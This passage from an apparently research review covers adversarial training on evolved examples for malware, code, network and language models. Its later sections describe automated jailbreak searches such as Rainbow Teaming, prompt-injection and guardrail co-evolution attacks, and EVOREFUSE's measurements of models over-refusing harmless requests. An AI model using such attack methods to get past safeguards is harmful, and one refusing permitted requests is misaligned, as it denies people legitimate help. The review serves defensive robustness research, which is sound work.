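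Results for Android apps are similar to those for Windows. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) found that retraining on altered feature values did not make detectors very robust to attacks that modify real apps. Retraining on real modified apps sometimes helped against other such attacks, but could make a detector worse at ordinary malware detection.

Working variants are also hard to renew. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes training on both working variants and feature changes made by PGD. PGD makes new changes for every mini-batch, whereas the working variants have to come from an earlier attack on the undefended detector. At AIMED's speed, making one variant of each of 1,500 files takes about 19 hours, so making new ones in every epoch would be slow.

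Research on using generated malware for defence remains limited. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, notes that most work measures only how well variants evade detection, and that existing tests of adversarial training often use the same attack for training and testing. One study that Rullo reviews found that adversarial training did not consistently protect against attacks other than the one used in training.

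Rullo also argues that searching for evasive variants works poorly against new malware campaigns, because the search needs a good detector to guide it and may not find a single successful variant when only a handful of samples are known. Phantomware instead generates feature vectors near those of harmless programs, and Rullo reports that this improves detection of unseen variants. The method builds no files and so needs no sandbox, but nothing guarantees that a working program could have these feature vectors.

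### Evolved variable names in source code

Valid variants are easier to make for models of source code than for malware detectors. Renaming a local variable consistently leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so software can generate real, valid programs this way without running them to check.

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes ALERT, an attack that renames variables in a program. A language model trained on code suggests replacements that fit the context, and ALERT keeps the 30 closest in meaning to each original name. It first tries a greedy search, starting with the most influential variables. If that fails, it uses a genetic algorithm in which each candidate is a list of old names and their replacements, for example "buffer" to "queue". The algorithm starts from the greedy search's best single replacements, then swaps parts between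 lists and makes random changes. A candidate's fitness is how much it lowers the attacked model's confidence in the correct answer.

Adding the genetic algorithm to the greedy search increased the attack's average success rate from 34.3% to 39.1% against CodeBERT and from 42.2% to 48.8% against GraphCodeBERT, two pre-trained code models. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the greedy search. The averages cover three tasks: finding vulnerabilities, recognising programs that do the same thing (clones), and identifying a program's author.

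Yang and colleagues then used ALERT to generate at most one example from each training program, added these to the original data and fine-tuned the models. Accuracy on the test-set examples, also generated with ALERT, rose from 0% to 87.6% for CodeBERT and to 92.3% for GraphCodeBERT.

These gains look larger than they are because the test used only examples that had fooled the original models, so accuracy started at 0%. Two of the three tasks have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of those right. Yang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models only on these old examples, not with a new attack, which can lower accuracy a lot, as it did with the retrained news classifier. They give no results for fine-tuning on random renamings, so the benefit of the search is unknown.

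The fine-tuned models did worse on examples from MHM, a random-sampling attack that drew on the same pool of names. CodeBERT's average accuracy on these was 67.9%, and on clone detection it was 59.3%, compared with 87.3% on ALERT's examples. Some of what the models learned was probably specific to how ALERT chooses names.

### How natural the new names are

Yang and colleagues designed ALERT to produce names that a programmer might choose. Four people with programming experience rated its changes close to 4 out of 5 on average. They rated those from MHM's original version, which picks names regardless of context, about 2.

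Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. The language model GPT-4 rated ALERT's examples 1.94 out of 5 on average, and Mu and colleagues consider more than 80% of them detectable. In one example from the paper, an attack changed "swapBlank" to "swapBlace".

GPT-4 was told that one of the two programs was adversarial, which may have lowered the scores. But six programmers also rated the examples, and 90% of the time their scores for ALERT were within one point of GPT-4's. The choice of programs may explain part of the disagreement, since the 2022 ratings covered only short functions that ALERT and both versions of MHM could attack successfully. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that more effective renaming attacks generally produce less natural code, so a search for errors should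 be expected to produce some awkward names.

Unnatural names matter more for attacks than for training. A reviewer may reject code with strange names, but the names don't make a vulnerable program safe, so its label stays correct. The risk in training is that a model may learn to treat code with such names as a special case, as it may with unnatural sentences.

Mu and colleagues also tested adversarial fine-tuning and compared it with their own method, which detects and repairs strange names. The table shows the share of successful attack examples that each fine-tuned model classified correctly in vulnerability detection. The last column is for RNNS, a renaming attack they used to test generalisation.

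| Model | Four familiar attacks, including ALERT | RNNS |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 73.0% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 66.0% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 82.4% |

All three models did worse against the unfamiliar attack, even though it also only renames variables. On clone detection, CodeGPT classified 20.8% of the examples from the familiar attacks correctly. This is well below chance, so fine-tuning seems to have left most of the original model's mistakes uncorrected. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial fine-tuning is unstable, but a single failed training run could also explain it.

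### Changes beyond renaming

Code models have other weaknesses that evolved names don't address. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) rewrote conditions and loops without changing what the programs did, and most of the models lost accuracy. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes training on altered programs as the main defence against such changes, but warns that this training can reduce performance on ordinary code or fail to protect against new attacks.

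Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, argue that searching only over identifier names produces examples that are too similar. Their method, Strike, uses a language model to rewrite parts of a program and then renames variables with a greedy search, so it has no population or crossover. Fine-tuning code models on its output improved their results on examples from several attacks and preserved their performance on unaltered code.

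Larger rewrites again raise the problem of checking that a program still behaves as it did before. Duan and colleagues could run the altered programs for only one set of vulnerability examples, because most code datasets consist of fragments that don't run on their own. For the rest, they relied on automatic code checks, similarity scores and human judgement, and they do not claim that the variants are equivalent to the originals. They also tested the fine-tuned models on fixed sets of altered programs rather than running a new search.

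## Network intrusion detectors trained on evolved traffic records: GAOR

A network intrusion detector usually takes traffic as a table in which each row, or record, summarises one connection in numbers such as its duration, packet count and bytes sent. As with malware features, changing these numbers can describe a connection that could never exist. In *GAOR*, Thompson and Suomalainen (2025) tried to make detectors more robust with a genetic algorithm and found more losses than gains. Their scores probably rest on very few test records, and their algorithm seems to have chosen columns of the table instead of evolving records. An earlier study of botnet traffic and other tabular data gives better evidence.

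### Valid and impossible records

The simplest validity rule is a range for each field. Other rules restrict combinations of fields. For example, a UDP record can't have TCP flags. A2PM, the method for altering records that GAOR builds on, has a pattern for each kind of rule. One keeps numbers within recorded minimum and maximum values, and the other allows only known combinations of categories.

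Fields that depend on one another are harder to handle, especially during crossover. Suppose a record contains a packet count, a byte count and the average packet size, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes.

| Record | Packets | Bytes | Stated average | Bytes ÷ packets | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | yes |
| Parent B | 40 | 48,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | yes |
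| Packets from A, the rest from B | 10 | 48,000 | 1,200 | 4,800 | no |
| Average of A and B | 25 | 26,500 | 850 | 1,060 | no |

Both children would pass a check of each field's range. Recalculating the average packet size repairs the last record, but the swapped one would still need packets of 4,800 bytes. Averaging always preserves linear rules, such as a host name being no longer than the web address that contains it, but it can break rules that involve multiplication or division.

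A valid record can also have the wrong label. If a search reduces a flood of requests to a few, the traffic is still possible but may no longer be an attack.

### What GAOR evolved

Thompson and Suomalainen tested random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of earlier ones. They used labelled traffic from 5G-NIDD, collected on a 5G test network in Finland, and from a second collection. They call the second one CIC-IDS2019, but the collection they describe and cite dates from 2017.

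The descriptions of GAOR's genetic algorithm conflict. In one passage it evolves adversarial records and keeps those that best evade detection, while in another it tunes the models' settings. The step-by-step implementation instead uses a software library, sklearn-genetic, to select features (table columns). In the library's *Source code for genetic_selection.gscv*, each candidate is a list of ones and zeros that marks which columns to keep, and fitness is mainly the classifier's accuracy in cross-validation. Crossover and mutation change this list, and the code never creates or alters a traffic record.

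On the CIC data, this step cut the random forest's columns from 40 to 29 and XGBoost's from 13 to 8. Thompson and Suomalainen may also have trained on altered records, since they describe changing values with A2PM, but nothing in the implementation shows that those records were evolved.

Even the column selection involved little evolution. The paper lists a population of 10, 10 generations, a 5% chance of crossover and a 1% chance of mutation. At these rates, the library's procedure would change only about five candidates in the whole run, so the algorithm would mostly choose the best of ten random sets of columns. The chart captions give other rates, as high as 50% for mutation, which would change about 50 candidates.

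The fitness function also did not select for robust detectors, because it measured accuracy on the training data without any attack. Thompson and Suomalainen recognise this problem and propose basing fitness on robustness in future work.

### Accuracy under ZooAttack

Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* describes ZooAttack as a black-box attack that estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and observing how the output changes. Thompson and Suomalainen used it with an XGBoost classifier for one test set and with LightGBM, another tree-based method, for the other. The table gives the accuracies they report.

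| Detector | ZooAttack with XGBoost | ZooAttack with LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 40% |
| Random forest with GAOR | 60% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 80% |
| XGBoost with GAOR | 40% | 100% |
| "No model" | 100% | 0% |

In cross-validation, GAOR barely changed detection accuracy, which went from 99.93% to 99.94% for the random forest and from 99.96% to 99.95% for XGBoost. The large losses were all in accuracy under attack, which GAOR was meant to improve. These results don't match Thompson and Suomalainen's conclusion that greater robustness lowers detection accuracy.

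All ten scores are multiples of 20%, as they would be if the test used five records. Thompson and Suomalainen do not state how many records they attacked. Five of the scores fall between 0% and 100%. If the test had used 100 records and every score in that range were equally likely, each of the five would have only about a 4% chance of being a multiple of 20%. The number five could plausibly come from Trusted-AI's *get_started_lightgbm.py*, a starter script for the software library that contains ZooAttack. The script attacks only the first five test images, but there is no proof that GAOR's test used it.

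If each score came from five records, the scores would be very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval would be 48% to 100% for a score of 100%, 15% to 95% for 60%, and 5% to 85% for 40%. XGBoost's fall from 100% to 40% would mean three more errors, and an exact test gives about a one-in-six chance of a gap that large between equally robust detectors. Its rise from 80% to 100% on the other set would come from a single record. Across both detectors and both sets, the number of correct answers would have fallen from 16 out of 20 to 11.

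The "no model" control makes the first column even harder to interpret. Thompson and Suomalainen don't explain how it made predictions, but they take its perfect score as a sign that these attacks are easy to detect. The score could also mean that the attack barely changed the records. Decision trees give constant answers between their thresholds, so a numerical estimate of the gradient can be zero. For instance, if a tree splits on duration at 0.50, moving a value of 0.47 up or down by 0.01 doesn't change the tree's answer.

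If this happened, the original detectors' perfect scores don't show robustness. It would also be strange for the GAOR versions to score only 60% and 40% on nearly unaltered traffic after reaching about 99.9% in cross-validation. An error in the test is therefore a serious possibility. GAOR's figures are weak evidence that its feature selection did harm and almost no evidence about training on evolved records.

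### Retraining on valid evolved records: MoEvA2

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, did retrain models on evolved records, and they built the validity rules into the search. Their genetic algorithm, MoEvA2, minimises three quantities:

$$g_1(x)=h(x),\qquad g_2(x)=\lVert x-x_0\rVert_2,\qquad g_3(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x,\omega_i)$$

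Here *h*(*x*) is the model's probability that record *x* is malicious, *x*₀ is the original record and each ω is a validity rule. The search succeeds when *g*₁ is below the model's threshold, *g*₂ is within the perturbation limit and *g*₃ is zero.

A penalty measures how far a record is from satisfying a rule. In the packet example, the swapped child's stated average is 3,600 bytes too low, and its true average is 3,300 bytes above the limit. Its total penalty would be the sum, 6,900, although MoEvA2 would give smaller numbers because it uses rescaled fields.

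The population starts as copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule. Mutation keeps each field in its range and doesn't change fields that an attacker can't control. Simonetto and colleagues argue that crossover helps preserve validity because children keep their parents' values, but this guarantees only the rules that concern a single field, so rules that relate several fields depend on the penalty.

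The botnet data had 756 fields and 360 rules linking them. Ordinary PGD made a neural network misclassify all 389 botnet test records, but none of the altered records was valid. Adding the penalties to PGD's loss still produced no successful attack, probably because the gradients of so many penalties conflict. MoEvA2 succeeded on every record, so evolution was useful here even though the model's gradients were available.

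The next table gives MoEvA2's success rate before and after adversarial retraining on its own examples. In the tests, the attacker could make changes four times as large as those used in training.

| Data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | Neural network | 100% | 0.8% |
| Botnet traffic | Random forest | 5.41% | 4.67% |
| Loan applications | Neural network | 97.48% | 85.20% |
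| Loan applications | Random forest | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| Windows malware | Random forest | 39.30% | 37.69% |
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 31.89% | 22.14% |

The result for the botnet network is far more certain than any of GAOR's results. The 0.8% success rate represents about three of 389 records, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.2%. But as in the Android malware experiment, the same algorithm made the training and test examples, and extra false alarms could explain part of the gain. Gains also varied widely, and the Windows malware detector hardly improved.

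Simonetto and colleagues used the loan data to make a comparison that the ER-APT experiments on images lacked. They retrained the neural network on either evolved or gradient-based examples, in equal numbers and made from the same original records. MoEvA2's success rate fell to 85.20% after training on the evolved examples, but only to 94.90% after training on the gradient-based ones. The evolved examples also protected better against the gradient attack, whose success rate fell from 9.85% to 2.70%, compared with 8.78% after training on gradient-based examples.

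This is good evidence that evolved records can be better training data when validity rules are complicated. But the gradient attack was weak, and examples from a stronger one might work as well. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of crossover, mutation and selection. Using about three times as many evolved examples lowered MoEvA2's success rate only a little further, to 82.00%.

A defence without evolved examples did about as well as training on them for both neural networks. Simonetto and colleagues added fields that record whether exactly one of two existing fields is at or above its average. An attacker who changes the existing fields must keep the new one consistent, which makes the search harder. The added fields reduced MoEvA2's success rate to 0% on botnet traffic and 80.43% on loans. For the random forest trained on loan data, evolved examples worked much better, reducing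 the success rate to 3.90%, compared with 19.73% for the added fields. Using both defences reduced it to 0.77%.

### Later work on tabular data

Genetic search is still a standard way to attack tabular models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes MoEvA2 as the state of the art among search-based attacks that respect validity rules. It also uses a combined attack that runs a faster gradient method first.

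Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found in *TabularBench* that, after standard training, a model's robustness to attacks that ignore these rules had no relation to its robustness to attacks that obey them. They also tested CutMix, a form of crossover without selection that makes a new record by mixing half the fields of two records from the same class. Combined with adversarial training, CutMix gave better robustness than five neural-network generators in 7 of 20 pairings of dataset and network. Random recombination can therefore be useful without a search for hard examples.

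Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms*, evolve records to supply examples of rare attacks. Their fitness function rewards records that look typical of their class, whether or not a detector misclassifies them. Two anomaly detectors must accept each record, and every field must stay within the range seen in real records of that class.

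The genetic algorithm turned five real records of one attack, ARP spoofing, into 1,000 synthetic ones. Separately trained anomaly detectors rejected 0.62% of its records on average across all classes, compared with 1.20% of those from a simpler statistical method. But the statistical method was about 190 times faster, generating 1,091 records per second against 5.7. The study measured validity, speed and variation between classes, but didn't test whether the records make an intrusion detector more robust. The 1,000 ARP records probably contain little information beyond the original five.

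### Evolved instances for algorithm selectors

With some structured data, a program can compute the correct label for every evolved example. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances* (2024), Hart, Renau and colleagues attacked neural networks that predict which of two methods will better pack a list of items into bins. First-fit puts each item in the first bin with room for it, while best-fit puts it in the bin that will have the least space left afterwards.

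Each candidate in the search is a mask that adds −1, 0 or 1 to each item's size. Item sizes range from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. After applying a mask, the program runs both packing methods to find which one actually wins. Fitness is the probability the network assigns to the losing method minus the probability it assigns to the winning one.

Recalculating the winner was essential. In one test on lists of 120 items, evolution produced variants that fooled the network for 293 lists. For 61% of these lists, every such variant had a different winner from the original, so copying the original label, as most of the image and text methods do, would have mislabeled all of those variants.

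Trying 500 random masks fooled the network on more than half of the 120-item lists and about 97% of the 250-item lists. Hart and colleagues used evolution only on the remaining lists, and it succeeded on about a third of the shorter ones and 29 of the 51 longer ones. However, evolution was allowed many more attempts, with 25,000 masks in each of ten runs. In one setting for the longer lists, the median number of masks needed was 50, the size of the first random population, so more random draws might have done as well in many cases.

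The search produced more than 25 million misclassified variants of the shorter lists and 4.6 million of the longer ones. Hart and colleagues suggest using them as training data but did not retrain any model on them. The 4.6 million variants come from only 29 original lists, so training a network on all of them would repeat the same few problems with slightly different item sizes.

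## Language models fine-tuned on evolved adversarial prompts

A program can compute which packing method works best for a list of items, but not the right reply to an open-ended request. When researchers evolve prompts for a language model, the label is a text, usually a refusal of a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one. A second language model, the judge, often decides whether an attack has succeeded. The search also has no numerical limit on how much it can change a prompt, and may rewrite every word. Often there is no original prompt to stay close to, so researchers use a list of the kinds of request to cover instead of a perturbation limit.

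### How Rainbow Teaming fills its archive

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each of many different kinds. Their archive is a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories (such as fraud or self-harm) and ten styles (such as slang or role play). Each cell holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

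1. It picks a random prompt from the archive as a parent, and a cell for the new prompt.
2. A language model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its style.
3. The search discards the new prompt if it is too similar to its parent.
4. The target model, which the search is trying to fool, answers the new prompt.
5. The judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt takes the cell.

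There is mutation and selection here, but no crossover. The search favors cells whose prompts are still weak, choosing each cell with a probability proportional to $e^{-F/t}$. *F* is the probability that the answer is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and *t* is 0.1. A cell with a score of 0.5 is therefore about 150 times as likely to get a new prompt as a cell with a score of 1. (The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, which would favor the strongest cells and contradicts the text.)

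Building on earlier prompts makes the search more effective. When Samvelyan and colleagues evolved trivia questions that a model gets wrong, the search filled 97% of the archive, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch. The search also takes a lot of computation. Filling one archive of 100 prompts took 2,000 rounds, about 14,000 batches of calls to language models and around two days.

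Some archives transfer between models better than others. Prompts evolved against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from Meta, succeeded against GPT-4o 48% of the time. Prompts evolved against Mistral 7B, which refuses fewer harmful requests, succeeded against Llama 2-chat only 1% of the time. A developer would therefore do better to evolve prompts against the model being trained than to reuse an archive evolved against a model that refuses less.

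### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives of adversarial prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B. They used the 1,200 prompts from 12 archives for training, paired with refusals written by Llama 2-chat 70B, and kept the other 300 prompts for testing. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
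| Held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| New Rainbow Teaming search, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

Attacks on the fine-tuned model almost never succeeded with the held-out prompts, which came from the same generator as the training prompts and targeted the model as it was before fine-tuning. When the search ran again on the fine-tuned model, it still succeeded in 39% of cells. Fine-tuning therefore made the model more robust, but much less so than the held-out prompts suggested. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and fine-tuning to help, but they did not try any.

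The PAIR result adds little because PAIR rarely worked even before fine-tuning. At that stage, Llama Guard labelled 14 PAIR prompts successful, and a classifier built for the benchmark labelled only one successful.

Fine-tuning barely affected general ability. Accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. A reward model's score for helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. However, mathematics problems rarely look dangerous, so these tests would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

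Giving the original model a standing instruction that stressed safety, without any training, lowered the success rate of a new search for adversarial prompts from 92% to 51%. Meta had already dropped that instruction because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower, at 39%, but it may also refuse too many harmless questions. Without a count of those refusals, it is hard to know how much of the improvement is worth having.

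The experiment also does not show how much evolution contributed. Fine-tuning the same model on refusals of ordinary harmful requests, or of adversarial prompts written from scratch, would be a useful control. Either might produce much of the same effect, as random variants did in the Sensei experiments.

### Judge errors as wrong labels

The judges look reasonably reliable, though less so than their raw agreement with human raters suggests. On a random sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 81% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 83% of the time. GPT-4 labelled 66% of the answers unsafe, Llama Guard 77% and the human raters 70% on average. If GPT-4 and a human rater had labelled answers at random at their respective rates, they would still have agreed about 56% of the time.

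A search makes a judge's errors a bigger problem because it selects prompts the judge wrongly flags along with those that really succeed. For example, if 50 of 1,000 candidate prompts produce a harmful answer, a judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 45 prompts correctly and about 48 wrongly. More than half of the flagged prompts would be errors, even though the judge would be right about 95% of the time.

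When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced pairwise comparison with Llama Guard's score, the search did better as judged by Llama Guard but worse as judged by GPT-4. In a separate experiment on cybersecurity, the automatic judge that guided the search rated every prompt a success against all four target models, while human experts rated only 80% to 94% of them successful.

If a false alarm involves a harmful request that the model had declined, the refusal added for training is still correct and the example is merely redundant. But when the request is innocent, fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse something it should answer. Rainbow Teaming's judge can't catch this mistake because it is given only the answers, not the prompts.

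Some newer methods try to limit the damage by also training on harmless requests. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes one that turns each attack a classifier labels as successful into a training pair favoring a short refusal over the harmful answer. Other pairs favor the original model's answers to harmless requests over refusals. These pairs should reduce general over-caution, but they don't correct the classifier's individual labeling errors.

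### Harmless requests that a model refuses: EVOREFUSE

Evolution can also search for the opposite error. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, evolved harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, such as cooking questions that use violent words figuratively. GPT-4o mutates each request by adding alarming context, sensitive words or strong emotion, and combines parts of the best variants. It then checks that the results are still harmless. The fitness of a request *x* is

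$$F(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\log p(\text{refusal}\mid y_k)+\frac{\lambda}{T_k}\log p(y_k\mid x)\Big]$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are sampled answers and $T_k$ is the length of answer *k*. The first term is high when a classifier recognises the answer as a refusal. The second is high when the model is confident in that answer, and λ sets its weight. The search usually moves to fitter requests but sometimes accepts a less fit one, to avoid getting stuck.

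Here, if the judge wrongly passes a harmful request, the model instead trains on a helpful answer to it. Three human annotators rated 93% of the evolved test requests safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. Two sets that other methods made from the same source of starting requests were also 2% unsafe, so evolution did not noticeably increase the errors. At the same rates, about 60 of the 3,000 evolved training requests would be unsafe and 150 debatable.

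Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a safety dataset, alone or with added harmless requests and helpful answers. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused. A good model refuses most jailbreaks and few harmless requests. XSTest and SGTest are existing sets of harmless requests, and the last column gives results for the evolved test set.

| Training | Jailbreaks | XSTest | SGTest | Evolved |
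|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 10% | 15% | 66% |
| Safety data only | 81% | 55% | 54% | 98% |
| With OR-Bench requests | 70% | 10% | 17% | 44% |
| With PHTest requests | 73% | 10% | 14% | 41% |
| With PromptAgent requests | 74% | 9% | 12% | 48% |
| With evolved requests | 74% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

Fine-tuning on the safety data raised the model's refusal rate on the jailbreaks by 21 percentage points, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 10% to 55%. Rainbow Teaming's tests, which used mathematics and exam questions, could have missed such an increase. Adding evolved harmless requests to the training data brought these refusals below their original level and kept about two-thirds of the gain against jailbreaks.

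Most of this correction did not require evolution. OR-Bench and PromptAgent supply requests rewritten by language models, and PHTest's come from a gradient-based search. Fine-tuning on any of the three reduced wrongful refusals on XSTest to 9% or 10%. Fine-tuning on evolved requests produced a rate only 2 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference of about five to eight of XSTest's 250 requests. The evolved requests had a much larger advantage on the evolved test set, but the same generator produced that set and their training data.

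Wu and colleagues also tested the search without recombination, their form of crossover, and fitness increased more slowly. Few of the studies of training data described so far have removed crossover on its own. But the test measured how well the search found refused requests, not how well a model trained on them behaved. Wu and colleagues also did not report a new search against the fine-tuned model, which could still wrongly refuse many requests of other kinds.

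Preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, moved the balance further towards helpfulness. With the evolved data, it cut wrongful refusals on XSTest to 5%, but it also cut refusals of jailbreak prompts to 67%.

### Evolved instructions for robots: Q-DIG

Success can be judged more objectively in robotics, because a simulator can check whether a robot completed its task. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced Q-DIG to find instructions that make robots fail. It tests models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A robot controlled by such a model may push a can when told to in plain words but fail when the same instruction is wordy or full of slang.

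Q-DIG keeps an archive with one instruction for each of eight styles. GPT-4o, which also sees a picture of the scene, rewrites existing instructions in new styles. The fitness of an instruction is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the robot's success rate with it. Fitness is highest, at 0.25, when the robot succeeds half the time, and zero when it always fails. Simply rewarding failure could favor instructions that no longer describe the task, which would make them wrong labels for the existing demonstrations.

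Srikanth and colleagues trained on 50 demonstrations of each task, divided among the original instruction and eight evolved ones. They compared this with training on simple rephrasings and on instructions from ERT, another automated method. ERT also feeds its most damaging instructions back into the next round, which makes it close to an evolutionary search without an archive. The table gives average success rates in simulation for three robot models, tested on the original instructions and on unseen ones from all three methods.

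| Training instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 76.9% | 76.8% | 33.9% |
| Rephrasings | 55.8% | 82.6% | 42.5% |
| ERT | 87.3% | 82.4% | 36.8% |
| Q-DIG | 82.1% | 82.3% | 49.4% |

Training on Q-DIG instructions improved all three models but was clearly the best method for only one. For π0.5, training on simple rephrasings worked just as well. In a second simulator, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60.5% of the time after training on rephrasings and 52.2% after training on Q-DIG instructions, compared with 37.0% before. Q-DIG did slightly better than rephrasing there when the comparison left out one task that the original model struggled with.

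Running the robot model is slow, so Q-DIG went through only 3 to 12 rounds, which gave the search little time to evolve anything. GR00T's success rate on instructions in their original wording fell from 77.0% to 64.8%.

In a small test on a real robot, success with one unseen instruction for pushing a can rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 attempts, and with another it rose from 8 to 9. Srikanth and colleagues did not report running the search again on the fine-tuned models.

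A follow-up by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, gives better evidence for evolution. They kept the instructions fixed and evolved 25 settings of the simulated scene, including object positions, lighting and camera angle. They fine-tuned each robot model on its own successful attempts in difficult scenes, so the simulator had confirmed that every training example succeeded. Averaged over ordinary and held-out difficult scenes, success rates were 7 to 12 points higher than after training on random scenes drawn close to the default.

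That random control was rather weak, however. Training π0.5 on random scenes drawn from the whole allowed range led to an average success rate of about 76%, compared with 69% for random scenes near the default and 81% for evolved scenes. For the other two models, sampling the whole range produced few or no scenes where the robot sometimes succeeded, so there was little to train on. Evolution seems most useful here for finding scenes that are difficult but still possible.

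### Attackers and defenders that evolve together

A single archive of adversarial prompts becomes outdated once the model has trained on it, so in attack-defence co-evolution each side keeps adapting to the other. Dong and colleagues note that the two sides need not adapt in the same way. Many recent methods train the attacker by reinforcement learning and use no crossover or population, even when the process is described as evolution.

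A few methods use evolutionary operators. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) applies mutation and crossover to successful attacks and updates the defending model in every generation. Older attacks get fewer mutations, leaving more of the search for newer ones. In *Evo-MARL* (2025), attack prompts mutate and compete while a group of defending agents trains by reinforcement learning.

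The defender can win this game by refusing every request, but that would make it unhelpful. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and rewards helpful answers to them. Wu and colleagues similarly mixed harmless requests into their safety data.

Co-evolution can expose a model to attacks that its developers did not supply. *MAGIC* (2026) reports that its attacker started with a pool of templates, then combined strategies and found styles that were not in the pool. *CoDeL* (2026) gives figures for a different threat, in which instructions are hidden in material that an AI agent reads.

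| What changes during training | Attack success at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Defender only, against fixed attacks | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |

The success rate of the fixed attacks fell to 4.5% within three rounds, after which training on them could improve the defender little. When both sides adapted, the success rate fell more slowly. The final 3.2% is better evidence of robustness than the 0.0% against fixed attacks because the attacker was still adapting, but it could also mean that this particular attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack. Testing the finished defender against a new attacker trained from scratch would help to distinguish these explanations.

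*FORK* (2026) tested every version of its attacker against every version of its guardrail, a safeguard that decides what an AI agent may do or disclose. Average attack success fell from 51.0% with the original guardrail to 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. Each new attacker then raised attack success against the guardrail it had trained on by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points, or only one to three of the 65 test cases. The test cases were also the training cases, so attack success on new cases could differ.

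Some of the gains therefore seem to last when the attacker searches again, as they did with Rainbow Teaming, but neither defence came close to stopping the attack. The later rounds in FORK may not have helped much. One attacker succeeded 35.9% of the time against the guardrail after two updates, and 37.5% of the time against the next guardrail.

An older attacker was sometimes more dangerous than the newest one. In FORK, the third version of the attacker did best against the original guardrail and the next two, but the second version did best against the guardrail after those. Training only against the latest attacker could therefore leave a model open to older methods. *CoER* (2026) addresses this by training its defender against both current and past attackers. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) argues for going further by scoring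 whole populations of attackers and defenders against each other, so that neither side adapts to only one opponent.

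## How synthetic data made without evolution compares

Evolved examples are worth making only if they work better than data that takes less effort to produce. Random variants gave most of the improvement that Sensei did on rotations and shifts. Other methods blend existing training examples, draw new ones from a generative model or prepare perturbations in advance, without maintaining a population.

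### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two training examples, including their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. For example, with λ = 0.75, mixup averages a cat picture and a dog picture pixel by pixel, weighting the cat 75% and the dog 25%, while CutMix covers a quarter of the cat picture with part of the dog picture. Both label the result "75% cat, 25% dog".

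Mixup resembles crossover that averages the parents, and CutMix resembles crossover that swaps their features. But both methods choose parents at random, whether or not they are hard for the model, and the parents often belong to different classes. Mixing takes very little compute because the program never has to run the model to choose parents.

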